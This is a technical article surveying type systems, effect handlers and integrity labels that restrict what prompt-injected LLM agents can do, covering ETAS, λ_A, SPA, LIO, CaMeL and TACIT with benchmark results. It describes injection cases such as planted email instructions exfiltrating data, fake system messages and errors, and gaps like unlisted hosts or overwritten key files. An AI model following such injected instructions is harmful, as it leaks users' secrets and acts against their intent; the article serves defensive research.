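1. Every active monitor checks the request. A workflow's monitor stays active while the workflow calls other agents, so delegation doesn't bypass the rule as it did in Goose. If any monitor rejects the request, the program halts.
2. If a handler inside the program covers the operation, the nearest one receives it.
3. Otherwise the request goes to the host, the trusted software that carries out real actions. The host checks that the operation is within the effect bound, then examines the actual arguments and the history of the run before it acts.

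The monitors come before the handlers, so a dry-run write has to pass the same check as a real one.

### What the theorems guarantee

For a program run, let t be its history, reqs(t) the sequence of operations that passed the monitors, and commits(t) the set of operations that the host carried out. Tan and colleagues proved three main results about the core of ETAS:

- The requests follow the summary and the actions stay within the effect type. In symbols, reqs(t) ∈ pref(A) and commits(t) ⊆ ε.
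- The requests follow the rule, so reqs(t) ∈ P. This holds whether the compiler proved it in advance or left a monitor to enforce it.
- Every operation that a handler intercepts stays in the history, and no handler can cause a real action that avoids the monitor or the host's checks.

These results hold for any model output of the right type. An attacker who controls every word the model produces still can't get the host to carry out an operation outside ε or change the order that P requires. But the theorems assume complete mediation and that the host's operations have no undeclared effects. A mail library that also wrote to disk, for example, would break the guarantee.

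As a further test, Tan and colleagues built a separate model of the monitors in Python. For 384 rules, they compared the model's results with a direct reading of each rule's meaning, on every sequence of up to six operations drawn from a set of three. The two agreed in all 419,712 comparisons.

### One approval and two writes

The sequence gww is in P, so a program can ask a person to approve one patch, then write that patch and a different one. The monitor checks only the names of operations, not which patch the person was asked to approve or how they answered. A program that requests approval, is refused and writes anyway produces gw, which is also in P.

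ETAS leaves these matters to other code. The `if` in `apply` tests whether the answer was yes. The host's argument check can require consent for the particular patch and permission for the files it changes. The theorems guarantee that this check runs before every real write, but its author is responsible for making it correct.

A stricter ordering rule would help only a little. The regular expressions in ETAS's core could limit a program to at most one write after each approval, but the notation developers use can only allow operations, forbid them or require one to come before another. Even under the stricter rule, a program could get approval for a harmless patch and then write a malicious one.

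One of Dongol's examples shows how an injection can exploit this. An agent reads an email, and its user, Alice, approves a reply. The software treats her approval as permission to send one message with any content. If the model obeys a planted instruction after Alice approves the reply but before the agent sends it, the agent sends her private data to the attacker. That message uses up the approval, so the software blocks Alice's reply. Under a rule like the one for `apply`, the approval would never run out, and the agent would send both messages.

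Dongol then changes the example so that Alice approves the exact message and the agent can send only that. ETAS assigns this kind of check to the host. An attacker who sees the messages and their order now learns nothing extra from the injection, as long as the model doesn't keep obeying planted instructions forever. A small leak remains if the attacker can measure timing. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected message passes the check and arrives one step early, so the attacker learns that the two match.

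### How Tan and colleagues tested the checker

Tan and colleagues used ETAS to write a coding agent called Nomo. They tested its 1,417-line component that decides whether to read a file or search the source code. Handlers supplied scripted model replies and tool results, so each of the ten scenarios ran the same way every time. Four scenarios finished normally and six stopped with a refusal at the intended point. The handlers dealt correctly with all 19 requests (12 model calls, five file reads and two searches).

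They also gave the compiler six short programs, two valid and four with a deliberate fault.

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval, then write | Accepted |
| The same program with a dry-run handler | Accepted |
| Write with no approval request | Rejected |
| Approval request moved after the write | Rejected |
| Write intercepted by a handler under a read-only rule | Rejected |
| Unhandled write in a program that declares no effects | Rejected |

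The fifth program is the hidden write from the dry-run example. The formal rules alone might have left it to a run-time monitor, because `pref` adds an empty sequence that breaks no rule. The compiler is more precise here and detects that the write request is certain to occur.

These are small tests of whether the checker works as designed, and it passed all of them. They don't measure how often injections fail, because no attacker took part and no live model produced the replies. Measuring that would require planting text in the files that Nomo reads and counting harmful actions both within and outside the bound.

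The rest of the evaluation concerns efficiency and self-revision. On 12 workflows, the compiler's optimisations reduced the number of tokens sent to models by 67.8%. In another experiment, an agent that answers financial questions revised its own code over five rounds, and its accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.9%. Before each revision ran, the compiler checked it against a fixed effect bound and fixed ordering rules. A revision can't loosen those limits, which is useful if injected text might influence the model that writes the revision.

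### λ_A, a calculus without effect types

Types for agents don't necessarily restrict what the agents do. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) presents a small formal language for describing how agents combine model calls, tools, loops and memory. Its type system checks that the parts fit together. Liu used the proof assistant Coq to prove that a well-typed agent either returns a result of the right type or stops at an explicit check, and that a loop with a limit of n steps ends within n steps, provided each model and tool call finishes.

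Liu used the language to check 835 agent configuration files from GitHub for mistakes such as a missing prompt or a loop with no way to finish. Under its rules, 94.1% of the files were incomplete, but many of them leave the missing parts to accompanying Python code. In a hand-checked sample of 50 reported errors, 27 were real.

In λ_A, every model call has the type `Text → Text`, and so does any tool that takes and returns text. A tool that looks up a word can therefore have the same type as one that posts a message to a stranger. Liu treats effects as implicit and sketches an effect system as future work. In that sketch, all tools share one effect, `io`, so it wouldn't separate reading mail from sending it. λ_A's limit on loops does cap how many rounds of tool calls a hijacked agent can make in one run.

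### Neither language records where data came from

In the code for `Reviewer`, the developer passes the proposed change to the model as data, separately from the system instructions. But the answer has the type `Patch` whether or not the change contained planted text, so the type doesn't show whether an untrusted source influenced it. ETAS can also restrict a function to types that a developer has declared suitable, such as `Patch`, but the declaration covers every patch, wherever it came from. Tan and colleagues mention information-flow control, the study of how data influences other data, only as related work, and contrast it with their own rules about requests and their order.

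The ETAS compiler would therefore treat both versions of the Project X program the same way. At run time, the host could compare the recipient with a list of permitted addresses. But if both the manager and the stranger are on the list, the host can't determine whether the user's request or an email led to the choice between them, because its history contains only operations and their arguments. A compiler could reject the unsafe version before it runs only if the types also carried integrity labels and `Mail.send` required a recipient labeled T.

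## How can the origin of data decide which effects are allowed?

To account for where data came from, a compiler needs rules that give every value an integrity label and check those labels whenever code calls an operation.

Most of the necessary rules come from research on keeping secrets. According to the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, the idea of checking a program's information flows before it runs goes back to Dorothy and Peter Denning's work in the 1970s. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access control and encryption don't directly ensure that an attacker can't infer secret inputs from a program's outputs. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012) point out in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* that the same policy can protect integrity. Untrusted data then takes the place of secrets, and consequential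 actions take the place of public outputs.

The rules below compare labels with the symbol ⊑, read as "may flow to". Trusted data (T) may go wherever untrusted data (U) may go, so T ⊑ U holds, but U ⊑ T does not.

### Explicit and implicit flows

When a program computes a recipient from the summary, untrusted data reaches the recipient through an explicit flow. An implicit flow occurs when untrusted data decides which code runs:

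```
if urgent(summary)
then Mail.send(director, summary)
else Mail.send(manager, summary)
```

The user supplied both addresses, so both are T. But the stranger can still choose between them by getting the model to write an urgent-sounding summary.

To catch this, the checker also keeps a label for the current point of control, usually called the program-counter label and written pc. It starts as T in a program that comes from a trusted source. It becomes U inside both branches of an `if` whose test is U, and returns to T after the branches rejoin.

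### A typing rule for labels and effects

Write τ@ℓ for the type τ with the label ℓ. An operation's signature now gives the least trusted label it accepts for each argument and for the point of control:

```
Mail.read   : Query@U → List Email@U             pc ⊑ U
Model.infer : (Text@U, List Email@U) → Text@T    pc ⊑ U
Mail.send   : (Address@T, Text@U) → Unit@T       pc ⊑ T
```

The label after the arrow is a starting point, and the labels of the inputs can raise it. For example, text from the model starts as T but becomes U if the model reads anything untrusted.

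The compiler derives statements of the form Γ; pc ⊢ e : τ@ℓ ! ε. Suppose op has the signature (A₁@k₁, …, Aₙ@kₙ) → B@m and accepts control labels up to k₀. The rule for requesting it is:

- **If** pc ⊑ k₀ and, for every argument, Γ; pc ⊢ eᵢ : Aᵢ@ℓᵢ ! εᵢ with pc ⊔ ℓᵢ ⊑ kᵢ,
- **then** Γ; pc ⊢ op(e₁, …, eₙ) : B@(m ⊔ pc ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ) ! {op} ∪ ε₁ ∪ … ∪ εₙ.

A branch raises the label of control:

- **If** Γ; pc ⊢ e₀ : Bool@ℓ ! ε₀ and, for both branches, Γ; pc ⊔ ℓ ⊢ eᵢ : τ@m ! εᵢ,
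- **then** Γ; pc ⊢ (if e₀ then e₁ else e₂) : τ@(ℓ ⊔ m) ! ε₀ ∪ ε₁ ∪ ε₂.

These illustrative rules combine the label of control from Hirsch and Cecchetti's *Giving Semantics to Program-Counter Labels via Secure Effects* (2020) with the separate limits for each argument that Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues check at run time in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Neither paper states the rules in this form or proves anything about the combination.

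The program `report` passes. Its point of control is T throughout, because it has no branches.

| Line | Labels of the arguments | Accepted labels | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `emails = Mail.read("Project X")` | T | U | U |
| `summary = Model.infer(request, emails)` | T, U | U, U | U |
| `Mail.send(manager, summary)` | T, U | T, U | U |

The version that takes the recipient from the summary fails on its last line. `first_address(summary)` is U, so the rule requires U ⊑ T, which is false. The program that chooses between the director and the manager also fails. Its test is U, so both branches have pc = U, and `Mail.send` requires pc ⊑ T. A false summary can still reach the manager because the signature accepts an untrusted body.

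The rule also links labels to effect types. Where pc is U, the compiler accepts only operations that allow untrusted control, so code in that region can't have `Mail.send` in its effect type. Hirsch and Cecchetti proved a similar result for a small language with memory and exceptions. In that language, if the control label is too high for writing to memory, a well-typed program's effect type doesn't include writes. They also record a control label in each function's type. A program can therefore define, anywhere in its code, a function that sends mail, but can't call it from a branch that untrusted data selected.

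*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a similar checker for agents' plans, but it gives each tool a single label for all its inputs. The checker combines the label of control with the labels of all the arguments, then compares the result with the tool's label. If `Mail.send` required T, this checker would reject `report` because of its untrusted body, but if `Mail.send` accepted U, the stranger could supply the recipient.

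On AgentDojo, turning on the check reduced one standard attack's success rate to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute the loss mainly to plans that passed untrusted tool results to actions requiring more trusted inputs. Setting a separate limit for each argument would allow some of these plans, such as those that use the results only in the body of a message.

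### Why a plan passes and the agent loop doesn't

In an ordinary agent loop, the model's output also determines which operation comes next. Written as a program, the loop looks roughly like this:

```
loop(history) =
  let next = Model.infer(history)
  match next with
    call op(args) → loop(history + op(args))
    answer text   → text
```

The `match` branches on the model's output, which is always U after the first untrusted read. Every later step therefore runs inside a branch that depends on untrusted data, so pc stays U for the rest of the run and no consequential action is allowed. Labeling the arguments separately doesn't help, because the choice of operation is itself U.

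The program `report` avoids this because it contains no such branch. If a planner writes the program from the user's request alone, before any software reads the mailbox, the program is T. The emails pass through it as values but don't affect which line runs next.

A conventional compiler finishes its work long before users run the program. Here the planner may write `report` seconds before it runs, so the checker has to run inside the agent, between planning and execution. SPA handles a request as follows:

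1. The planner writes a complete plan. It receives the request, the available tools and short descriptions of earlier results, but not the contents of those results.
2. A validator checks that the plan is well formed. The planning language has only six kinds of step and allows no arithmetic or user-defined functions, which makes it easy to determine what each step depends on.
3. The checker goes through the plan in order, calculating labels and comparing them with each tool's policy.
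4. An interpreter executes the plan exactly as written.

If any stage fails, SPA abandons the request without returning the error to the planner, so the planner can't keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passes. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead returns type errors to the model and lets it try again. Returning errors doesn't expose the planner to injected text as long as both the rejected plan and the error message are free of untrusted data.

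An error during execution is riskier, because its message may quote an email. A plan based on that message would be U. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) solves this with a practice phase, in which the agent tests draft plans on artificial data. The agent runs a plan on real data only once it works in practice.

### Checking labels in a handler

An effect handler can enforce the same limits at run time if values carry their labels while the program runs. In the following sketch, the handler for `Mail.send` receives the label of control along with the arguments and the resumption:

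```
Mail.send(to, body), pc, resume ↦
  if pc ⊔ label(to) ⊑ T
  then { deliver(to, body); resume(()) }
  else if approve(to, body)
  then { deliver(to, body); resume(()) }
  else ()
```

The handler asks the user only if the point of control or the recipient is untrusted. A stricter handler would refuse without asking. There is no test for `label(body)`, because `Mail.send` accepts any body.

Kolluri and colleagues make an equivalent check without effect handlers. Before each tool call, their software compares the label of the decision and the label of each argument with separate limits in the tool's policy, and it can refer a failed check to a person. *APPA* (2026) describes tool contracts that can also include conditions on earlier actions. Developers can leave some labels out without weakening the check, because a call that passes with incomplete labels would also pass with the complete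 ones.

A run-time check can be more precise than a compile-time check. The compiler must treat every email as U because of the signature of `Mail.read`. A handler could label messages from the manager's authenticated account as T, and then accept a recipient taken from one of them. Stefan and colleagues favour run-time labels partly because new users and new kinds of data can appear while a system runs.

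When a handler refuses an effect because of untrusted data, the refusal can create an implicit flow, in which the data affects actions that don't use it directly. If the handler drops the resumption, none of the remaining actions happen. If it resumes the program with an error value, later code may branch on the error.

Exceptions cause the same problem, because an exception thrown in one branch can prevent code after the branch from running. Pottier and Simonet's type system, the basis of the FlowCaml language, restricts which effects may follow an expression that might throw an exception. Hirsch and Cecchetti use a simpler, stricter rule. Applied to integrity, it means that if untrusted data can trigger an exception, that data must also be allowed to influence the program's memory. Their work covers memory, exceptions and nontermination, but not handlers that can resume a program. For those,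 a type system would also have to treat resuming or not resuming as a branch.

### LIO and the rising label

LIO, the Haskell library that Stefan and colleagues developed, protects most values with one "current label" for the whole computation. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) gives two rules for it:

- Reading data with label ℓ changes the current label from c to c ⊔ ℓ.
- Writing to a destination with label ℓ is allowed only if c ⊑ ℓ.

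An agent's current label starts at T and rises to U when the agent opens the emails. LIO then blocks any action that requires T. Even a message to the manager with fixed text would fail, because the current label covers everything the program can reach.

A function called `toLabeled` avoids this by running part of the program separately. Slightly simplified, the Project X task becomes:

```
sealed = toLabeled(U, Model.infer(request, Mail.read("Project X")))
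Mail.send(manager, sealed)
```

The current label rises to U while the inner computation reads the emails, but returns to T afterwards. The rest of the program receives the summary as a sealed value labeled U. It can pass this value to a version of `Mail.send` that accepts sealed bodies, but opening the value would raise the current label to U again.

LIO also lets developers set a "clearance", an upper limit on the current label. A payment routine with a clearance of T couldn't open untrusted data, so it would fail at the read, before it attempted a payment.

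Zhou and colleagues reused LIO for agents that write Haskell code. An agent can start a second agent inside `toLabeled`. The second agent keeps its tools after reading untrusted data, but LIO blocks any call that the agent's raised label doesn't permit. The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. All four models resisted all 105 standard attacks even without LIO's checks, so the researchers simulated a worst case in which any agent that read an injection received it as its only instruction. The table gives each model's results out of 735 runs.

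| Model | Attacks resisted without checks | Attacks resisted with checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

AgentDojo's scoring wrongly counted 29 of these runs as successful attacks, and Zhou and colleagues corrected those results by hand. The test is strong evidence that the checks can limit what injected text makes an agent do, because they stopped the attacks even when the model followed every injection. But they also blocked legitimate work.

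### Branches that don't run

A run-time check can miss an implicit flow if it updates labels only as code runs. Consider this program:

```
delayed = false
if mentions_delay(summary) then delayed = true
if not delayed then Mail.send(manager, summary)
```

If the summary mentions no delay, the assignment in the second line never runs. A simple monitor leaves `delayed` labeled T, so it treats the last test as trusted and allows the message, even though the emails determined whether the manager would receive it. This kind of leak has been known since the 1970s, and Garby and colleagues describe one in CaMeL, an agent defence that tracks labels at run time.

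A compiler examines the assignment whether or not it will run, so it can label `delayed` as U and reject the program. LIO blocks the message because the program has to open the summary to test it, which raises the current label to U. In Garby and colleagues' language, a program can't change trusted state from an untrusted branch. For agents, this state is the conversation with the model, and the run stops if code in an untrusted branch tries to add to it.

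### What each kind of check can guarantee

The strongest of the usual guarantees is noninterference, which for integrity means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the trusted outputs. The formal definition below adapts one for secrets from lecture notes by Chong, in *Language-Based Security*. Write s₁ =_T s₂ if two states agree on everything labeled T, and ⟨c, s⟩ ⇓ s′ if program c, started in state s, finishes in state s′. Then c is noninterfering if, for all such states,

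s₁ =_T s₂, ⟨c, s₁⟩ ⇓ s₁′ and ⟨c, s₂⟩ ⇓ s₂′ together imply s₁′ =_T s₂′.

Suppose s₁ and s₂ differ only in that the stranger's email contains an injection in s₂. Let T be the list of messages sent and their recipients, and let U be the message bodies. If both runs of `report` finish, each sends one message to the manager, and only the body can differ. The version that takes its recipient from the summary may write to different people in the two runs, so it violates noninterference.

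The dependency core calculus, a small language that Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 1999, guarantees noninterference for programs without effects. A program can open a labeled value only while computing a result whose type is at least as restrictive as the label. Checking the result is not enough when programs have effects. Hirsch and Cecchetti give the example of a program that writes 1 or 0 to memory, depending on a secret, but returns the same empty result either way. They translate such programs into pure ones that return the contents of memory along with the ordinary result. The check on results then covers the writes too, so noninterference for the pure language carries over to the language with effects.

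The definition above applies only when both runs finish, so an attacker may still be able to make a program stop or run forever. Hirsch and Cecchetti can rule this out by treating nontermination as another effect.

Because a language model can produce different outputs from the same inputs, Garby and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of all possible outcomes. They require that, for two starting states that agree on everything trusted, letting more of the unfinished runs finish could make the two sets of probabilities equal. If every run finishes, the probabilities of the trusted outcomes must be equal. If runs fail to finish 2% of the time from one state and 4% from the other, the statistical distance between the outcomes (half the sum of the differences in probability) is at most 3%, the average of the two failure rates.

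They used the proof assistant Lean to prove that every program in their language, including agents that generate and run code, meets this condition. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the model.

Explicit secrecy is a weaker guarantee that allows implicit flows. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues proposed it in *Explicit Secrecy* to describe what taint tracking guarantees. Taint tracking follows data as a program copies and transforms it. According to *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019), a single run satisfies explicit secrecy if the commands it carried out, without the tests that selected them, form a program that does not leak.

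The same idea can apply to integrity. If the urgent summary goes to the director, the program that remains after the tests are removed always writes to the director, so it passes. If the recipient is `first_address(summary)`, it still depends on the emails after the tests are removed, so the program fails.

The JavaScript study also defines an intermediate condition, observable secrecy, which keeps the tests but replaces each branch that didn't run with an empty command. The table shows what each kind of check can guarantee if the labels are correct and mediation is complete.

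| What the check follows | When | Possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Copied and computed data | During the run | Explicit secrecy |
| Copied and computed data, and the branches that run | During the run | Observable secrecy |
| All data that the computation has read, as in LIO | During the run | Noninterference for runs that finish |
| Data and control on every path, as in FlowCaml | Before the run | Noninterference for runs that finish |

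Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy to protect confidential data in their agent, FIDES. They argue that full noninterference would essentially forbid any action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read any secret data. One reason to deal with explicit flows first is that an attacker can exploit an explicit flow in the same way whatever value passes through it, as *Liberalizing Dependency* (2010) points out. In the mail program, an explicit flow would let the stranger supply any address, while the implicit flow offers only a choice between two people the user named. *A Type System for Data-Flow Integrity on Windows Vista* (2008) deliberately ignores implicit flows but acknowledges that they violate noninterference.

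CaMeL reruns a failed plan in a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover. Whether a run fails can reveal one bit of a secret, and Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker who can exploit the loop repeatedly could recover the whole secret bit by bit.

### Endorsement

Some tasks need untrusted data to influence a trusted argument. If a user asks the agent to reply to whoever wrote about the budget, the recipient has to come from the emails. Endorsement allows this through a deliberate, checked decision to treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. It could be an operation with its own signature:

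```
Endorse.address : Address@U → Address@T    pc ⊑ T
```

This signature would need an exception to the earlier rule that an untrusted argument always makes the result U. A trusted handler could show the address to the user and resume with a result labeled T only if the user confirms the address. The program may then pass the result to `Mail.send`. Requiring trusted control prevents an untrusted branch from requesting the endorsement. Garby and colleagues achieve something similar by adding the control label to the result, so data endorsed in an untrusted branch stays U. They also prove that endorsing untrusted data can't weaken the separate protection for secrets.

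Endorsing data has wider consequences than approving one action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential tool call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten after one question instead of asking the user to approve each call. But if an attacker has added an eleventh task and the user overlooks it, endorsing the email authorises that task too. Separate approvals would give the user another chance to notice it.

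A planner can also include endorsements in the plans it writes. Garby and colleagues allowed this in an agent they tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 attack-free runs when it could use endorsements and 30 when it couldn't. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 31 and 26. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against the version with endorsements. The planner wrote the endorsements before the agent read any outside data, so an injection couldn't add one. However, Garby and colleagues warn that overusing endorsements could let injections through.

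### LLMEffect

*LLMEffect* applies labels and effect types directly to programs that call language models. Sen presented it in June 2026 in the student research competition at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages. The system labels data before it enters a model call, so that a checker can find sensitive data on its way to an outside service. It also attaches a state to the model's output, and the program has to move the output through the required states before using it in a dangerous operation, such as a database query or a shell command. LLMEffect also limits an agent's loops, with separate bounds for steps that make progress and steps that recover from errors.

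Little evidence about LLMEffect is public. The abstract describes the design and outlines a Python implementation with a static analyser, but reports no proofs, benchmarks or error rates. It also doesn't specify what counts as validating the model's output, though that would largely determine how well the system protects against injection. For example, a check that the output is a well-formed email address would accept both the manager's address and the stranger's.

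## Can a compiler keep model-written code from misusing protected data?

Integrity labels keep untrusted data from choosing an agent's actions. Secrets also need protection when an agent's code has to use them, because the model that writes the code may be hostile or may have just read an injection. A compiler can prevent leaks if every program passes through it and the code receives the secrets in a type that restricts their use.

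Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built a system of this kind called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). Martin Odersky designed the programming language Scala, and TACIT relies on capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3. An agent that uses TACIT writes programs instead of calling tools directly:

1. The model writes a short Scala program and submits it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.
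2. The Scala compiler checks the program's types. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and can try again.
3. If the check succeeds, an interpreter runs the program, which can reach files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's own library.
4. The output goes back to the model, which writes the next program or answers the user.

Existing agents such as Claude Code can use TACIT without modification, and on two standard benchmarks agents did about as well with it as with ordinary tool calls. But an agent that keeps its own tools can bypass the compiler by reading a secret file directly. The project's documentation, *TACIT* (on GitHub under the research group's name, lampepfl), therefore advises users to switch off the agent's built-in shell, file and web tools.

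### Capture sets in Scala

Scala writes a value's capture set, the list of capabilities it may use, after a `^`, so `Logger^{out}` is the type of a logger that may use the file `out`. For functions, the set goes on the arrow:

```
val save = (s: String) => f.write(s)   // String ->{f} Unit
val tidy = (s: String) => s.trim       // String -> String
```

The compiler works out the set from the function's body. `save` uses the file `f` from the surrounding code, so `f` goes into its set. `tidy` uses no capabilities, so its set is empty. That makes `tidy` a pure function, and Scala writes the type of a pure function with a plain arrow.

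Suppose a function captures the set C and a program passes it to code that allows the set D. The compiler accepts the function if D covers C:

A ->{C} B is a subtype of A ->{D} B if C ⊆ D

A capability also counts as covered if D covers every capability it uses. In an example from Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview*, a logger writes to `out`, so a function that uses the logger is acceptable wherever D contains `out`. If D is empty, the function may not use any capability.

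An empty capture set is therefore a stronger guarantee than an empty effect list in Effekt. Variables also count as capabilities, so a function that increments a counter captures it. If variables didn't count, code could copy a secret into one and print it later.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Odersky and three colleagues described the underlying calculus in 2023. *What's in the Box* (2025) extended it to capabilities stored in general-purpose data structures such as lists, and found that capture checking took less than 15% of the compile time for Scala's standard library. The core type system has computer-checked proofs of soundness. Scala's developers still call capture checking experimental but expect to stabilise it soon.

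### The Classified wrapper

When a program reads a protected file, TACIT returns a `Classified[String]` instead of an ordinary string. Slightly simplified, the wrapper has three methods:

```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
  def aggregate[U](x: Classified[U]): Classified[(T, U)]
  def reveal(using CanAccess[T]): T
```

`map` applies a function to the secret and wraps the result. `aggregate` combines two secrets into one wrapped pair. `reveal` returns the secret itself but requires a `CanAccess` capability, which the agent never receives.

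The compiler accepts this program, which removes stray spaces from a key:

```
val key = readClassified("secrets/api-key.txt")
key.map(k => k.trim)
```

It rejects this one:

```
val key = readClassified("secrets/api-key.txt")
key.map(k => println(k))
```

The rejection takes four steps:

1. Printing requires a capability, which I/O code normally receives automatically. Call it `io`.
2. The function passed to `map` prints, so the compiler infers the type `String ->{io} Unit`.
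3. The signature of `map` requires a pure function, in this case `String -> Unit`.
4. The empty set doesn't cover `{io}`, so the compiler reports a type error and the program never runs.

In one test, an agent tried this with a GitHub key. Another agent tried to write protected text to a file from inside `map`, and the compiler rejected that too. The second attempt was probably well meant, since the file was in the folder of secrets. The agent should have used `writeClassified`, a separate operation for saving wrapped text to a protected file.

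The wrapper also blocks implicit flows. For example, a program could try to print "yes" if the key starts with A and "no" otherwise, without printing the key itself. The compiler rejects this inside `map` because both branches capture `io`, and outside `map` because the test returns a `Classified[Boolean]` and `if` needs an ordinary Boolean. The wrapper resembles a sealed value in LIO, except that the compiler enforces the seal before the code runs and the agent's code can never open it.

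### File access that ends with its block

A program gets access to files by asking for a folder and supplying a block of code that may use it. The operation has roughly this type:

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)
    (block: FileSystem^ => T)(using IOCapability): T
```

Access is supposed to end when the block does. A program might try to keep it by returning a function that reads a file later:

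```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The returned function has the type `() ->{fs} String`. But `T`, the type of the block's result, can't mention `fs`, because `T` belongs to code outside the block, where `fs` doesn't exist. The compiler therefore rejects the program. In a test run, it rejected an agent's attempt to return a list of file handles for the same reason.

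Opening a new block also requires `IOCapability`, so a function inside `map` can't get file access of its own. Network access and external commands work the same way, with a list of permitted hosts or commands in place of the folder. The types determine whether code can use files at all, and a run-time check refuses any path outside the chosen folder.

### Three requirements and a restricted language

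Odersky and colleagues set out three properties that a language needs for this design to work.

| Requirement | Meaning | A possible leak without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability safety | Code can't forge a capability or hide that it needs one. | A type cast makes a function that writes to a file look pure. |
| Capability completeness | Capabilities govern every effect that matters for safety, except those that the software contains at run time. | Code inside `map` contacts a server through an unchecked Java library. |
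| Local purity | A type can require that a particular computation uses only certain capabilities, or none. | `map` has to accept a function that prints the key along with one that trims it. |

Capability completeness is close to complete mediation. Ordinary Scala lacks the first two properties because it allows casts, reflection and unchecked libraries, which programmers sometimes need. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted version of the language for untrusted code. This version forbids unchecked casts and pattern matches, reflection, and the annotations and library features that switch off checks. It also requires capture checking, including for changes to variables, and lets code use a global object only if that object is safe.

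A developer can vouch for a library that uses forbidden features by marking it `@assumeSafe`. Scala's example is `CheckedMailer`, which shows the user each email and sends it only if the user agrees. The agent's code can call `CheckedMailer` but not the ordinary mailer it uses. A handler that asks the user for approval would achieve the same result. In both cases, the compiler does not check that the code actually asks the user.

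Safe mode allows exceptions because common operations such as division can fail. A function inside `map` could therefore reveal a key's first letter by throwing an exception only if that letter is A. TACIT guards against this at run time by turning exceptions into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any other result.

The implementation is less settled than the design. An early public version enforced the restrictions by searching each program for forbidden patterns, which is weaker than a check inside the compiler because the search can miss code constructions its developers didn't anticipate. A newer version uses both the search and the compiler's safe mode by default. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet proved that safe mode ensures capability safety and local purity.

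### Secrets that the user can read and the agent can't

The user may want to read a summary of a secret contract, while the cloud model that runs the agent must not receive it. TACIT therefore has two output channels, one that returns to the model and one that goes only to the user's terminal. Ordinary text appears on both. A wrapped value appears in full on the user's channel and as `Classified(****)` on the model's.

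To write the summary in the first place, the agent passes the contract to a second language model that may read secrets, typically one running on the user's own computer:

```
val contract = readClassified("secrets/contract.txt")
val summary  = chat("Summarise this contract:", contract)
println(summary)
```

`chat` takes a wrapped string and returns a wrapped string, so the user can read the summary but the cloud model can't. The wrapper persists between turns. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can compute the length with `map`, and again only the user learns the answer.

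The second model has no tools, and researchers call such a model quarantined when it reads untrusted text. An instruction hidden in the contract can make it write a false summary but can't make it send anything. The types guarantee that `chat` passes no capabilities to the model, but they don't control what the service stores, so whoever runs the model has to ensure that it keeps nothing from one request to the next.

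### What the threat model covers

Odersky and colleagues trust the compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the checked code, and the local model. They distrust everything else, including the cloud model, the agent's software, the programs it submits, and any text from outside. They assume the cloud model may be cooperating fully with an attacker.

Against that attacker, TACIT aims to keep classified data away from unauthorised destinations. Injected text can still influence the agent, but any code the agent writes as a result must pass the type check.

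According to the paper, a harmful injection must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability the agent doesn't have. This leaves out misuse of a capability the agent does have. If an agent has access to a project folder to fix a bug, an injection in a code comment can tell it to delete the other files there. The program would still type-check, and no private data would leak.

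The newer documentation, on the page *TACIT* in Glama's directory of agent tools, says that the wrapper "protects confidentiality, not integrity". Under the default settings, an agent can wrap its own text and overwrite a protected file with it. One such file lists the keys that can log in to a computer. If that file is in a folder the agent may use, an injection could get the agent to put the attacker's key in it. An administrator can prevent this by making protected files read-only.

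The newer version also lets a program send wrapped data to a permitted host, either to log in to a service or as the body of a request. Confidentiality therefore depends on the list of permitted hosts. According to the documentation, if the administrator doesn't set a list, the only limit is the set of hosts that the agent's own program names, so a hostile agent could name the attacker's server. Anyone relying on TACIT to protect secrets should set the list, especially now that developers are building other agents on it. These include ATC, a coding agent for the terminal, and CapybaraClaw, an always-running agent presented in Scala Days' *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*.

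### The leak test

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder containing API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of ten injections, for 120 trials. Some injections were simple instructions in developers' notes. Others imitated system messages, faked an error that required a password to fix, described the secrets as harmless test data, or supplied Scala code for reading them.

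In another 11 trials, the user's own request was malicious. In five of these the user asked for secrets outright, and in six the user gave a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency. The researchers ran all 131 trials twice, once with the wrapper and once with secrets as ordinary strings, and checked whether any secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | No leak with the wrapper | No leak without it |
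|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 injections | 120 | 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 11 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 injections | 120 | 117 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 11 | 3 |

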